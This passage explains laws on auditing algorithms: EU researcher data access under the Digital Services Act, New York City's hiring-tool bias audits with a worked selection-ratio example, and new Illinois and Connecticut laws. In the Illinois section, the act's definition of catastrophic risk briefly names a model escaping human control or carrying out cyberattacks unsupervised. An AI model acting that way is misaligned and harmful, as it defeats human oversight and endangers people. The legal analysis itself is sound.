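The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to some data, but only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It provides two routes to this data, both for research on "systemic risks" such as the spread of illegal content or harm to fundamental rights.

The simpler route covers data that anyone can see on the platform, such as public posts and the number of people who viewed them. Academics and researchers at non-profit organisations can use it if they are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and can keep the data secure. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing this kind of access.

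The other route covers data that the platform does not make public. It opened on 29 October 2025, when the Commission's detailed rules took effect. A researcher must belong to a research organisation and apply to a national regulator, which vets the application and then sends the platform a formal request. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that sharing them would seriously endanger security or confidential information. The regulator decides whether to accept the objection.

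A vetted researcher gets data, but not necessarily permission to run experiments. For example, the researcher could request records of how a platform ranked posts, but would be analysing inputs that other people had chosen. According to Cen and Alur, the same act also requires yearly independent audits of whether these platforms meet their obligations, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

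The act does little for auditors of credit or tenant scores. A credit bureau normally isn't a very large online platform, so researchers have no right to its data under these provisions. A person it scores can ask for an explanation under data protection law, as the Austrian phone customer did, but an auditor who wants to compare groups would have to persuade many people to ask.

### New York City's hiring audits

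New York City's Local Law 144 requires an employer that uses an automated tool for hiring or promotion to first get an independent bias audit, repeat it every year, publish a summary and notify candidates (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). The law covers tools whose score, classification or recommendation substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to Crowell's *New York City Delays Enforcement Date for AEDT Law* (2023). Fines go up to $1,500 per violation.

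If a tool selects candidates, the auditor must calculate each group's selection rate and divide it by the rate for the most-selected group. If the tool only scores candidates, the auditor uses the share of each group scoring above the median in place of the selection rate. The groups are defined by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by both together, but not by age or disability.

Suppose a tool scores 500 women and 500 men, and 220 women and 280 men score above the median. The rates are 44% for women and 56% for men, a ratio of 0.79. If the employer then interviews only the 50 people with the highest scores, and five of them are women, men are nine times as likely to get an interview. An auditor could not infer this disparity from the ratio at the median.

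The law sets no pass mark. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The audit also doesn't have to check whether high scorers turn out to be good employees.

Employers have often published nothing. In early 2024, researchers from Cornell University, Consumer Reports and Data & Society had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 bias audits and 13 notices to candidates. An outsider can't tell from a website whether the other employers broke the law, because some may not use such tools and each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered.

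The city's enforcement agency had the same difficulty. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the agency's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's team found 17 potential cases the agency had missed, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the agency handled complaints.

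According to a newsletter from the Comptroller's office, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the agency struggled most when employers did not disclose that they used AI or post an audit. This is a serious weakness in a law that depends on complaints, because candidates who don't know that a tool scored them have no reason to complain, and the employers with the most to hide are the least likely to tell them. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city has promised improvements. DCI performs such audits itself, so it would benefit from stricter enforcement.

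### What Illinois and Connecticut require

A new Illinois law covers very few algorithmic systems, and a Connecticut law doesn't require anyone to audit a scoring tool. O'Neil welcomed both laws, though on the Super Data Science Podcast she wasn't sure whether the Illinois one covered all algorithmic systems.

| | New York City | Illinois | Connecticut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Tools for hiring and promotion | The largest general AI models | Employment tools, for disclosure; AI models, for a voluntary pilot |
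| Independent audit | Every year | Every year from 2028 | Not required |
| What the auditor checks | Differences between groups | Whether the developer follows the act and its own safety plan | In the pilot, protection against chosen harms |
| Would the toy lender need an audit? | No | No | No |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies its audit requirement to companies that have trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

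These companies must publish a plan for managing "catastrophic risk". The act defines this as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised, or escaping human control. The auditor checks whether the company has followed its plan and the act's other rules on safety and disclosure. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says companies must show that they comply "with their own standards".

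This is nearly the opposite of a black-box audit. The auditor gets all the materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted documents, and must assess the company's internal controls. The Illinois General Assembly did not require the auditor to query the model. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. The company may require the auditor to work on its premises and take no copies. The public gets a summary and a redacted report.

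If an employer used one of these models to rank job applicants, the Illinois audit would not examine who got interviews. The state has been preparing separate rules on telling people when AI is used in employment decisions, but had postponed them by mid-June 2026, according to the Washington Legal Foundation.

The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) applies to any technology whose output, including a score or ranking, is a substantial factor in decisions such as hiring, promotion or dismissal. If an employer deploys such a tool on or after 1 October 2027, it must notify the person before making the decision. The notice must name the tool and explain its purpose, which kinds of personal data it uses, where the data come from and how the tool assesses them. Companies may withhold trade secrets but must say that they are doing so. The Future of Privacy Forum's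 *SB 5 in Five* describes these duties as requiring notice, not an audit or assessment.

The part of the act closest to an audit requirement is a voluntary pilot scheme that runs from 1 July 2027 to June 2030. The state will approve up to five independent organisations to verify that AI models meet standards for preventing injury, property damage, privacy violations and other harms. Each organisation proposes which risks it will check, how to measure them and what level is acceptable, so the scheme could in principle cover discrimination by a scoring tool. A company can use its verification as evidence only when a private party sues it for personal injury or property damage, so the maker of a hiring tool has little reason to join.

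A less prominent change may matter more to employers. Since 1 October 2026, the use of an automated tool has been no defence against a discrimination complaint in Connecticut. But under the Connecticut General Assembly's law, the state's human rights commission or a court may consider whether the employer tested for bias, including how good, recent and broad the tests were, their results and how the employer responded. An employer that got the equivalent of New York's 0.79, looked no further and interviewed the 50 highest scorers would have a poor defence. The rule might also discourage some employers from testing, since a bad result that they ignored could be used against them.
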